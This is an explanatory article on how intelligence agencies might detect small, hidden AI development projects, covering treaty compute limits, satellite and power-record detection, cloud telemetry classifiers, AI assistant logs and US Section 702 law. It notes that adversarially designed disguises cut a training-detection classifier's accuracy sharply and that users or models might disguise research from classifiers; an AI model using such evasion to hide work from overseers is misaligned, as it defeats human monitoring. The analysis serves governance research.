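# Signals and cyber intelligence collection against small AI projects

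## What small AI projects are, and why satellites and power records miss them

Signals intelligence is information that agencies draw from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. Cyber intelligence comes from secretly entering computers and networks, which the agencies call computer network exploitation. Either method can yield content, meaning what is in a message or file, or metadata, meaning who sent it, when, from where and how much data was sent. Governments have long used both against foreign armies, terrorist groups and weapons programmes. Some researchers now propose also using them to find AI development, in case a team tries to build a dangerous system in secret.

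A hidden project here means AI work that its developers conceal from authorities who would want to know about it. The developers might be a company, a few academics or a branch of government. A large hidden project needs land, power lines and hundreds of staff, any of which can expose it. A small one may need only a few people and a room of machines, so the usual ways of finding data centres work badly against it.

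### How small "small" is

Researchers measure a project's size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre AI chip released in 2022. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the unit at 989 trillion 16-bit arithmetic operations per second. The paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, contains a full draft treaty under which states would halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human ability. Any set of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) would have to move into a declared and monitored facility, whether the chips are in one place or work together over a network.

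The 16-chip limit follows from two other limits in the draft, which cap the total number of operations used to train a model. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. On fairly optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so an owner of undeclared chips could reach the lower limit easily but the upper one only slowly. Scher and colleagues also wanted a limit that hobbyists would not cross by accident. They concede that enforcement at 16 would be hard, but say the limit might still have to fall to 8.

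A project with eight chips can do useful research. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 technical innovations behind the pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) of two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the computing used in the experiments of the paper that introduced it and noted the hardware. About half of the 36 would have been possible on no more than 8 H100s. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, came out of experiments on a single machine with eight chips of a 2016 model, which together run at a fraction of one H100's speed.

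Most of the gaps in Barnett's count make small teams look more capable than they are. Published papers leave out failed experiments, and many innovations needed much larger follow-up tests before anyone trusted them. The amount of hardware used to develop new innovations has also roughly doubled each year, and if that trend holds, the median innovation of 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s. In the other direction, the count may overstate the hardware a small team needs, because the researchers in his sample had less reason to save compute than a team with eight chips would. The finding also covers only the invention of techniques, which is far from enough to train a leading model.

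Still, techniques matter to anyone trying to hold AI development at a fixed level, because they let other people do more with the same chips. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) calls a cluster the size of Barnett's "effectively undetectable" because he knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters in the world. He adds that a proper analysis was outside the paper's scope. The draft treaty's hardware rules would allow eight chips, but a separate article on AI algorithms would forbid the team's research. An inspector who found the machines would therefore still have to learn what the team was doing with them.

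A more radical argument is that the dangerous system itself, and not only the techniques, might need very little computing. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) discusses a scenario that was common in AI safety writing a decade or two ago, in which a small team with hardware that would fit in a basement builds a system that improves itself from unimpressive to superhuman within weeks or months. The argument for this scenario is that people learn from far less data than language models do, which suggests that much more efficient learning methods exist, and a team that found one could do without a data centre. Byrnes studies the brain partly because he expects that someone may build AI that works in a similar way.

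One reply is that discoveries made with little computing power tend not to work at larger scale. Scher cites industry researchers who report that many ideas that do well in small experiments do poorly in large ones, and a 2025 analysis which found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on how much computing power the user applies. A team that wanted to know whether its idea worked would have to run bigger tests, which are easier to detect. This reply is good against a team that is improving today's language models but weaker against a team with a brain-like method, because all the evidence for it comes from the kind of AI that such a team would have abandoned.

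### What satellites and electricity records show

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory examined how well the established detection methods work on smaller facilities, comparing sites of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents. The table gives their figures for power and cooling. The last column, from Scher and colleagues, shows how long each site would need to reach the treaty's upper limit.

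| H100-equivalents | Continuous power draw | Cooling equipment outside | Time to 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | About a day |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 12 days |
| 100 | 100 kW | Small outdoor condensers | 117 days |

Almost all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so a data centre's cooling plant distinguishes it from other buildings in satellite images. The plant is conspicuous at 10,000 H100-equivalents because the chips fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres but need cooling equipment normally found at much larger buildings. In the US, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. An analyst can therefore look for a row of cooling towers beside a small building.

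At 1,000, the site no longer looks unusual. Its air-cooled chillers are long boxes on a roof or concrete pad, like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100, the whole installation fits inside a 12-metre shipping container, with the kind of air-conditioning unit found on 43% of US commercial buildings. Drones and aircraft give sharper pictures of the same exterior, but they need access to the airspace above it.

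Electricity records become less useful for smaller projects in much the same way. Chips that train a model run day and night, so the site's demand is high and flat, whereas a shop or an office uses far less power after closing time. But aluminium smelters, paper mills, large hospitals, cryptocurrency mines and other data centres can have similar demand. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 100 kW. Those figures cover only buildings that somebody has labelled as data centres, and an investigator would also have to pick out a 100 kW load from millions of ordinary commercial customers in the United States alone. The investigator needs the electricity company's cooperation to see the records, and a project that generates its own power does not appear in them.

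A cluster at the treaty's limit of 16 chips gives neither method a usable signal. At the same ratio of power to chips, it would draw about 16 kW.

The often-quoted threshold of 10 MW is uncertain because it comes from one piece of open research, a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to find data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed every one below, but there were only four of those, with capacities from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single study shows what is possible at 10,000 H100-equivalents and does not establish the smallest site that anyone could find. Intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images and more analysts. The reasoning about cooling equipment does not depend on Clymer's sample, however, so the fall in visibility below 10 MW is better supported than the exact point at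 which it begins. Scher and colleagues similarly expect sites of 10,000 chips to be relatively easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100.

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. If sites are deliberately concealed, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret ones of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents. Sales records put a rough upper limit on the number of hidden chips. Of about 20.2 million AI chips in the world, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave something like a million unaccounted for. That limit constrains very large hidden sites but hardly affects small projects, since a million chips would supply ten thousand clusters of 100.

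Small projects are also becoming more capable, because better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. If that continues, a capability that today takes a 10,000-chip site, large enough for satellites to find, will take 1,000 chips in about two years and 100 in a little over four. By then it will fit in a site that satellites cannot find. The draft treaty bans much research on algorithms for this reason, so it depends partly on detecting small research teams.

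### Proposals to use intelligence agencies

Because buildings reveal so little, several authors look to communications, computers and people instead, with varying confidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research institute RAND, lists national intelligence activities, including signals and cyber intelligence, as one of six largely independent layers of checking. The others include technical monitoring of chips, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. The paper notes that states have used such intelligence methods for decades and might do so without the other side's consent, but also that the methods are adversarial, that third countries would find the results hard to check, and that their effectiveness is "unclear".

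That verdict applies to a much easier target than a small project. Baker and colleagues consider projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and their case for intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews relies on large groups being hard to keep silent. Meta's paper on Llama 3 lists 529 contributors. Baker and colleagues write that a violator could make intelligence work less effective by confining the work to a few well-vetted people, as a small project would from the start.

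Article X of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives intelligence agencies a formal role. Each party would check on the others by "National Technical Means", an old arms-control phrase that the draft defines to include satellite, aerial, cyber and signals collection. The parties would promise not to interfere with one another's collection or frustrate it by deliberate concealment, in wording borrowed from the 1972 treaty that limited anti-missile defences. No state would be required to spy. Scher and colleagues think that fear of a rival's secret project would be motive enough. The United States and China would each run its own verification effort and receive everything that the treaty's technical body learned.

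Suspicion could then lead to a challenge inspection, which is an on-site visit. The treaty's Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would have to agree unanimously, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. No party would face more than 20 such inspections a year. That might be plenty for large data centres, but for small projects intelligence agencies would first have to narrow thousands of plausible buildings down to a few addresses. The promise against concealment would help little here, because it binds only governments, and a private team may be hiding from its own. In their notes to the treaty, Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence community to notice large efforts, but they are less sure about a few researchers with commonly available hardware. Their tables of methods for locating chips, which range from sales records to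 sting operations, have no row for signals or cyber intelligence at any size.

Other authors leave such collection out. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods, including remote sensing, customs data, financial intelligence, inspections and location tracking built into chips, but not interception or hacking. Its discussion of energy monitoring briefly mentions that a state might obtain electricity-grid data by espionage. Wasil and colleagues warn that coarse energy measurements may catch only large violations. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals and credit only two, Baker and colleagues' paper and a 2025 catalogue by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, with using cyber or signals intelligence to find hidden sites. They could have counted the draft treaty as a third, given its definition of National Technical Means.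 They doubt the method because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building and a careful team can disconnect the machines from the internet.

In a 2026 paper, Scher distinguishes gathering intelligence on known high-risk people and organisations from searching for projects that nobody yet suspects. For known targets, he proposes intercepting communications and monitoring financial records for chip rentals and hiring. He compares the search for unknown projects to past efforts to find secret weapons programmes, but considers it harder because chips and data centres are the only ingredient of AI research with a notable physical footprint, and the research needs relatively few of them.

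Most of this discussion assumes a general ban on small-scale AI development, but no such ban is in force today, and Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement is missing. An agency that found eight H100s training a model in a rented unit would usually have found a start-up or a university group doing lawful work. To collect against such a team now, it would need some other ground, such as smuggled chips, a foreign government behind the project or evidence of a planned attack.

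## Deciding where to look: the traces a small project leaves

A search for a small project has to begin with people and with companies' customer records. No agency can read everything, so it first needs a reason to look at a particular person or firm.

### Known suspects and unknown projects

The easier task is to watch people the agency already considers high-risk, such as a dealer with a history of smuggling chips or a researcher who has vowed to defy a ban, because the agency has a name, can find that person's accounts and can compare this month's behaviour with last year's.

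To find an unsuspected project, an agency must first decide who might run one. Scher would start with people who have the right skills. The estimates he cites range from thousands, counting only technical staff at leading AI companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. He considers tens of thousands a reasonable figure. An agency could keep a list of that length, but nearly everyone on it would be doing lawful work, and it might omit the people running the project. For example, a team pursuing the brain-like AI that Byrnes describes might come from neuroscience and never have worked on language models.

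Without a suspect, the agency can look only for activity that resembles a hidden project, and a young AI company resembles one closely. In both, a few people leave their jobs, rent or buy chips and avoid talking about their plans. Scher guesses that a ban would cut total effort on advanced AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If so, this behaviour would be far more suspicious under a ban than it is today.

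Scher expects that a few violators might give themselves away by publishing their findings or organising events out of conviction. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, already analyses open scientific literature. Scher thinks inspectors could do the same with AI papers, but this method catches only people who are not hiding.

### From a lead to a selector

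A lead might be a chip dealer's report of an odd order, a tip from a former employee or a name in another suspect's messages. To collect communications, an agency usually has to turn the lead into selectors, identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers that pick out one user's messages. An analyst who starts with a company would look up its directors, find the accounts they use, confirm that each account belongs to the right person and check that the law allows collection against that person. Messages from the first account may then reveal colleagues and suppliers, whose identifiers can also become selectors.

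Section 702, the main US law for collecting foreigners' messages from American companies, does not allow a person's name or a key word as a selector, so an agency cannot ask an email company for every message that mentions a training run. This means the method works well for following up on a suspect but badly for finding one.

Agencies also have more leads than their analysts can follow, so governments rank what they want to know. In the United States, the Director of National Intelligence turns the president's guidance into a ranked list, the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which agencies use to divide up their effort. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that agencies prioritize intelligence on foreign "frontier" AI projects that may affect national security. "Frontier" usually refers to the most capable models, which take thousands of chips to train. An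 officer who wanted to spend time on a five-person team would have to argue that its methods made it important despite its size. A high ranking brings staff and money but no new legal power to obtain anyone's records.

### Who holds the traces

A small project can leave at least seven kinds of trace, nearly all of them with private companies.

| Trace | Who holds it | How strong a sign it is |
|---|---|---|
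| Messages among staff | Email, chat and phone companies | Strong if the agency can read the content; otherwise shows only who works together |
| Hiring | Recruiters, payroll firms, tax and visa offices | Weak, because ordinary start-ups hire the same people |
| Chip purchases | Manufacturers, dealers, customs offices | Strong for large orders, weak for one or two servers |
| Payments | Banks and card companies | Weak alone, but useful for linking a firm to its real owner |
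| Dataset and software downloads | Hosting sites, internet providers | Weak, because many people download the same files |
| Cloud rental | Cloud providers | Moderate; shows how much computing a customer used and often what kind |
| AI assistant accounts | AI companies | Potentially the strongest, if the company keeps the logs |

Messages are good evidence because colleagues tell one another what they are trying to build. But five people who share a room can settle most questions aloud. Scher points out that research is difficult and people benefit from recording their ideas and experiments, so a written record often exists. In a small team, much of it will be in notes and code that nobody emails.

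Chips are harder to do without. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected that tracking chips through the supply chain would be more reliable than looking for secret data centres, because few companies make chips. Dealers can also find out who their customers are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that sellers in high-risk cases collect a buyer's registration number, owners, executives, intended use and the address of the machines, then screen the names against government blacklists. However, the screening data may miss an owner behind several layers of companies, and a front company can have a declared business that explains the purchase. Such checks are also easier to justify for large orders than for a single eight-chip server, although some dangerous uses may not need exceptional computing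 power.

Payments and downloads are mostly useful in combination with other evidence. Bank records can show that one account pays a server dealer, the rent on an industrial unit and a known researcher's salary. A team that trains a model from scratch may download many terabytes of text. The hosting site can log the account, and the internet provider sees the volume. Students and hobbyists download the same popular files, so the log means little unless other evidence points to the same team.

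### What a cloud provider can see

A team that rents chips leaves more traces than one that owns them. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) found from privacy policies and interviews with cloud providers that the companies generally hold a customer's name, billing address, card details, internet addresses and login times. For billing, providers log which hardware the customer rented and for how many hours. They also monitor power use and the traffic between machines to keep the service running, and some record how hard each chip is working. A customer can falsify much of the identity information but can hardly alter the billing records.

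A provider can use billing records alone to calculate the most computing a customer could have done, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed and the time rented. Multiplying the result by utilisation, the share of top speed that the chips actually reached, gives a better estimate. Eight H100s rented for 30 days could perform at most about 2 × 10²² operations, which is above the level at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require approval. At 40% utilisation, they would perform about 8 × 10²¹, which is below it. A provider without utilisation data therefore might not know whether a small project needed approval.

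Training data, code and saved copies of a model may stay on the provider's disks long after the work ends. Heim and colleagues note that providers design their systems so that they typically cannot inspect the code and data customers run. A provider that manages the encryption keys could open stored files if a legal order required it, but a customer may hold its own keys.

Without reading any files, a provider may be able to tell what sort of work the chips are doing, which researchers call workload classification. Heim and colleagues expected large training runs to show steady use of the chips, regular traffic between machines and little traffic to the internet. They cited a program that identified AI workloads with 95% accuracy in a research data set, but warned that real customers would vary more and that a 5% error rate might be too high for reports to a regulator. Under their plan, providers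 would also ignore most customers and examine only those with very large numbers of chips. A search for small projects can't use that filter, and there is no traffic between machines when all eight chips are in one server.

Later work fits small projects better. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed deliberate disguise as an untested problem. Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari reported a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They took nine basic readings, including power draw, temperature and memory use, once a second during about 1,400 runs on nine models of Nvidia processor. Their program told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It averaged 95.2% on disguises that were new to it, but its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% when the disguise's designer had studied the program's inner workings.

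Rahman and Tajdari explain why training is hard to hide. After each prediction, a training run calculates how to correct the model, which takes about twice as much computing as the prediction. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy as ordinary use for the same amount of text. They tested machines with one to eight chips, the size of a small project, and caught at least 99.6% of the disguised runs that used several chips at once.

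Even so, the program is a poor way to find suspects. It mislabelled about 3% of other work as training, so 10,000 customers who never trained a model might produce about 300 false alarms. The correct alarms are a bigger problem, because chip readings do not show what the model is for. Each cloud company also has only its own records, so a team that divides its work among several providers looks small to every one of them. For this reason, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that cloud companies share warning signs, as banks do to detect fraud.

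None of this works against a team that owns its machines, because the team also controls the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that problem by clamping a probe to the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they separated training, ordinary AI use and other computing with 97% accuracy. But somebody has to attach the probe, so this method could help an inspector who already has access to the hardware but not an agency that is still trying to locate it.

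### Identity checks on cloud customers

Cloud records lead to a person only if the provider knows who its customer is. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, as banks do. According to a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn, *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, providers and their foreign resellers would have to keep written programmes for checking foreign customers. Providers would also have to tell the department when they knew that a foreign customer's business could result in a large AI model useful for cyberattacks.

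The proposal has not become a binding rule. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, gives the end of public consultation on 29 April 2024 as the latest step, and *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, in AGORA's database of AI policy, lists it as not yet enacted. The reporting duty was also based on a 2023 executive order on AI that President Trump rescinded in January 2025. The identity checks are based on a separate 2021 order. Even if the rule took effect, the checks would not apply to Americans who rent chips in the United States. In its comments, the trade group i2Coalition (2024) objected that a provider could not reliably identify foreign customers without collecting information from all customers, including Americans.

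Chip export rules have since introduced identity checks. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires buyers of certain chips licensed for China to screen their own remote users. In November, Commerce went further with a rule that its export-control office, BIS (2026), says is designed to stop foreign firms from getting round chip restrictions by renting computing in third countries. The rule, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), requires data centres and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who owns them.

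The November rule targets much larger users than a small project. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. One customer with eight chips would not reach it, although the threshold covers linked data centres together. The rule may still help a search indirectly, because a provider that must learn who owns its larger customers may ask smaller ones too.

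### AI assistants and shrinking teams

Many researchers now write code with AI assistants that run on an AI company's servers, and their accounts may hold a fuller record of a project than the team's email. People choose what to tell each other in an email, and usually write it afterwards. An assistant's log can contain the researcher's instructions, the code and files they supplied, the commands the assistant ran and the errors those commands produced, all in order. It can also include failed experiments, which people seldom describe to anyone. Even a researcher who works alone and writes to nobody may explain the whole project to an assistant.

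These logs might also help with the harder task of finding projects that nobody suspects. AI companies already run classifiers over their customers' prompts and the models' answers to catch prohibited uses, and Scher thinks it would be fairly easy to have them flag AI research too. The company could then notice a project without starting from a selector. Under today's law, however, such a classifier would mostly flag legitimate engineers, and Scher warns that users or the models might disguise the work.

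An agency can obtain only the logs a company has kept. Companies keep logs for different periods, and some business customers negotiate terms under which the company stores little or nothing. A team can also avoid the company by running a downloadable model on its own machines. Scher notes that running a model takes relatively few chips, so monitoring would give high confidence only if it covered nearly all chips.

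As AI systems take over more of the research, the other traces will become scarcer. A team that hires fewer people produces fewer messages and salary payments, and has fewer potential informants. Scher expects that once AI can do the research by itself, a project will need only computing power. AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, especially models small enough for consumer hardware. Close monitoring of AI systems does, in his view, raise fewer legal and moral objections than close monitoring of people, but that helps only where the AI runs on chips that somebody is already monitoring. One person with a server and a downloaded model might leave little more than the record of buying the machine.

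## Ordering US providers to hand over data under Section 702

An agency that has linked a suspect to an email account or a rented server still needs the company that runs it to hand over the contents. Lawyers call an order to do so compelled disclosure. Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2008, lets the agencies choose the foreigners abroad whose messages US companies must hand over. A court approves the rules once a year, so the agencies don't need a court order for each person. Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but the agencies still collect under an approval the court gave in March.

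The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 originally required a judge to approve every target. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the Bush administration bypassed that requirement after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and went to the FISA court only after the press exposed its programme in 2005. In May 2007 the court insisted on approving each target individually. The administration complained that this took too many resources and left a gap in intelligence. Congress responded by passing a temporary law that August and Section 702 the following year.

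### From certification to collected data

Each year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence sign one or more certifications. A certification describes a broad subject on which the agencies may collect, such as international terrorism, and does not list individual targets. It comes with rules on whom the agencies may target, how they must protect information about Americans (minimisation procedures) and how they may search what they have collected.

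The whole package goes to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges hear the government's case in secret. They check whether the rules comply with the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, and they study reports of past violations. According to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the court rejected a new certification on drug trafficking in February 2025. The judges wanted two agencies' rules to spell out the stricter test that the Act applies to information about Americans. The government amended the rules, and the court approved them in April.

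Analysts then choose the targets. Each target must be a non-US person whom the agency reasonably believes to be outside the United States. The agency must also expect to obtain intelligence on a certified subject from that person, but need not suspect the person of anything. "US person" covers US citizens, permanent residents, groups made up largely of either, and US companies. Only the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs most US signals intelligence, and the FBI may collect under Section 702. Analysts must write down the facts behind each selector, and Justice Department lawyers review every NSA targeting decision afterwards.

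Under these conditions, the NSA could target some members of many small AI teams but not others. Suppose three Canadians in Toronto work with two colleagues in Boston. The NSA could target the Canadians if they had intelligence on a certified subject, and it would receive their messages to and from Boston. It could not target the Boston accounts, even if their owners were foreigners on a short visit. It also could not target a Canadian as a pretext for reading the Boston colleagues' mail, a practice known in the law as reverse targeting. In 2024 Congress also banned all collection of messages that only mention a target.

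The government obtains the messages by serving a directive on the provider. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2022 FISC ECSP Opinion* (2023) describes this as an order to assist "immediately". A company may challenge a directive before the court, and the government may ask the court to enforce one. A company that still refuses risks being held in contempt. Companies that comply have legal protection against lawsuits from their customers.

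The government gives the provider the selectors, and the provider returns the matching communications. The types of data returned depend on the service. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), by the anoni.net community, cites Apple's transparency report, which lists photos, email, device backups, subscriber details and connection records among the data that a FISA order can require. A cloud account could also hold an AI team's code and experiment records. The provider cannot hand over content it cannot decrypt.

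Four agencies may hold the raw results: the NSA, the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center. The FBI may normally load raw data into its own systems only if the target is relevant to an open, full national security investigation. Analysts search the stored material, which the law calls querying. Unlike a selector, a query term can be the name of a person or company, but the search must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. A query collects nothing new, so an analyst who searched for an AI start-up's name would see only messages the agency had already collected from targets' accounts.

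ODNI estimates that Section 702 had 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 in 2024 and 268,590 in 2023. The number of people is probably lower, because an agency that cannot tell whether two accounts have the same owner counts them as two targets. FISA powers that require an individual court order had only 606 targets in 2025. Adding a five-person team would hardly increase the work of Section 702 collection, so a small project's exposure depends on whether the law allows an agency to target it.

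### Whether a private AI project counts as foreign intelligence

Agencies may use Section 702 only to acquire "foreign intelligence information", which the Act defines by subject. Several of the subjects depend on the term "foreign power", which covers foreign governments, bodies they control, foreign political organisations, international terrorist groups and groups that spread weapons of mass destruction. The table compares the definition with a private foreign AI project and with the certification subjects the government has made public.

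| What the information must concern | Would a private foreign AI project fit? | Nearest known certification |
|---|---|---|
| "actual or potential attack or other grave hostile acts" by a foreign power or its agent | Only if the team worked for a foreign power | Foreign governments |
| Sabotage, international terrorism or the spread of weapons of mass destruction between countries, if a foreign power or its agent is responsible | Only if the team helped terrorists or a weapons programme | Counterterrorism or counterproliferation |
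| "clandestine intelligence activities" by a foreign spy service or its agent | Only if the team worked for such a service | Foreign governments |
| International trade in illicit drugs | No | Counternarcotics |
| "a foreign power or foreign territory", where the information relates to US defence or security | Arguably, if its work threatened US security | Foreign governments, if a state is involved |
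| "a foreign power or foreign territory", where the information relates to US foreign affairs | Arguably, for instance if a treaty restricted such work | Foreign governments, if a state is involved |

If the information concerns a US person, it must be "necessary" to the purpose and not merely related to it.

The best argument for including a private team relies on the phrase "foreign territory". A government lawyer could argue that if a laboratory abroad is building a system able to attack American power grids, that is a fact about foreign territory that bears on US security, whoever owns the laboratory. A critic could answer that this reading would cover almost any foreign business with some military use. The court has not publicly applied the phrase to AI. The weapons clause is a weaker basis, because the Act defines weapons of mass destruction by physical means such as explosives, toxic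 chemicals, pathogens and radiation. A dangerous model is not such a weapon, although a team that trained one to help somebody make a pathogen might fall under the clause.

A project that met the definition would also have to fit an approved certification. ODNI lists four subjects to date, none of which is AI: foreign governments and related entities, counterterrorism, counterproliferation of weapons of mass destruction, and counternarcotics. A state laboratory, or a company working for a foreign army, would fall under foreign governments. A privately funded team with no link to a state, terrorists or weapons would probably fall under none of the four. The court's order of March 2026 is still secret, so the government may have added a subject that ODNI has not listed.

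US agencies could still learn about a private team indirectly. They might target a foreign official to learn about that official's government, and the official's messages to colleagues might also describe an AI company. The same could happen with a private researcher who advises a ministry. This would work better for projects that the local government already knows about than for those hiding from it.

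Congress addressed a similar gap for drugs in April 2024 by adding drug trafficking to the definition, without requiring a foreign power's involvement. The court approved the matching certification a year later. AI might not require a new definition if the court accepted the argument about foreign territory, but it would require a new certification, and the repeal in June removed the provision that let the government submit one.

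### Which companies must help

A directive binds only an "electronic communication service provider". Until 2024 the term mainly covered telecommunications carriers, services such as email that let users send and receive messages, companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public, and any other communication provider with access to messages in transit or in storage. It also covered these companies' officers, employees and agents.

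One company argued that it was none of these. The surveillance court agreed in 2022, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review upheld the decision in 2023. ODNI's *Release of 2022 FISC Opinion and Order* refers only to "certain services", and heavy redactions hide the company's identity. The national security blog emptywheel quotes the appeal judges' reasoning that the last of the four kinds covers only businesses that provide a communication service giving them access to messages. The judges added that the government could ask Congress to change the law. The National Criminal Justice Association's *Privacy advocates dispute data center provision in wiretap bill* cites unnamed sources who say the company offered a data centre service.

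In April 2024, Congress expanded the law's definition of a provider to include any other service provider with "access to equipment that is being or may be used" to carry or store communications. According to the law firm ZwillGen, three small edits mean that a provider no longer has to offer a communication service, that access to the equipment is enough without access to the messages, and that a company's "custodian" can also receive a demand. ZwillGen had warned that an earlier draft appeared to cover data centres, business landlords, shared workspaces and hotels. The final text excludes businesses that serve primarily as public accommodation, dwellings, community facilities or food service establishments, but it has no exception for data centres or office landlords.

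The Biden administration promised to use only a small part of this power. In a letter to Senate leaders, Attorney General Garland (2024) committed the Justice Department to applying the new wording "exclusively to cover the type of service provider at issue" in the court case. The department said there were extremely few such companies, and that it would give Congress a classified list of them and report every six months on its use of the wording. *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (Warner, 2024) records the Senate Intelligence Committee's understanding that Congress intended the same limit.

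The limit is not in the statute. Garland left office in January 2025, and a later Attorney General could apply the definition as broadly as its wording allows. Members of Congress would learn of any wider use from the reports, but the public would not. In May 2024 the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, and other groups asked the government to disclose the type of provider. They argued that any foreign target likely to react to news about data centres had already reacted. Warner's committee said it would write the limit into a later bill, but ODNI's 2026 report describes the definition without mentioning the limit. A current Senate bill, S. 3893, would narrow the definition.

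For a small AI project, the question is which of its suppliers the definition reaches.

A cloud company that rents chips to anyone who pays is selling computer processing to the public. It fits the older wording, so the government would not need the 2024 change to order it to hand over data.

**Colocation companies** rent out space, power and an internet connection for machines that the customer owns. Their staff can touch the machines but usually cannot log in to them. Before 2024 these companies had a good argument that they were not providers, and the company that won in court may have been similar. The 2024 wording appears to cover them. Whether the Justice Department's promise would shield them depends on a classified list. Even a willing company might have little to hand over beyond the customer's contract and a record of traffic volumes.

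**AI chatbot companies.** No public ruling or official statement settles whether these companies can be ordered to hand over data under Section 702. Such a company stores its customers' conversations and processes their requests on its own servers, which looks much like storage and processing for the public. It could argue that it sells answers, not computing. The 2024 wording would probably defeat that argument, because the company has access to the servers that hold the messages. But the government has promised to use that wording only for the type of company involved in the litigation, which was almost certainly not a chatbot company because the case began before chatbots were in wide use. A directive under the older wording therefore seems more likely, and the company could contest it.

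### Americans' messages and the warrant dispute

Targets write to people in the United States, so Section 702 also brings in messages from people whom the agencies could not lawfully target. The agencies call this incidental collection. If a targeted foreign AI team buys servers from a dealer in Texas, the emails between them go into a database that an FBI agent can later search using the dealer's name. The agent needs approval from a supervisor or an FBI lawyer and must write down the factual basis for the search, but does not need a warrant.

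ODNI's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* counts 119,383 FBI searches for Americans' data in 2022, 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The Record's *New data shows increase FBI searches on Americans* gives a comparable figure of 2,964,643 for 2021. Part of the drop followed a change to the FBI's software, which now leaves Section 702 data out of a search unless the agent chooses to include it. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General reports that compliance improved after this and other reforms, though problems remained.

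The two latest figures are too low because the FBI did not count searches made with a certain filter. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, by critics of the practice, describes how the filter let FBI agents pick from a list of people in contact with a target and read their messages. Justice Department lawyers learned of the filter in August 2024, and it stayed in use until early 2025. Nobody knows how many searches agents made with it, or whether those searches were proper, because the department has no access to the historical data.

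The main court case on the dispute concerns Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent resident whom federal agents arrested in 2011 as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists. The government revealed only after his sentencing that some of its evidence came from Section 702 surveillance. He withdrew the plea, lost a motion to exclude the evidence, pleaded guilty again and appealed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026).

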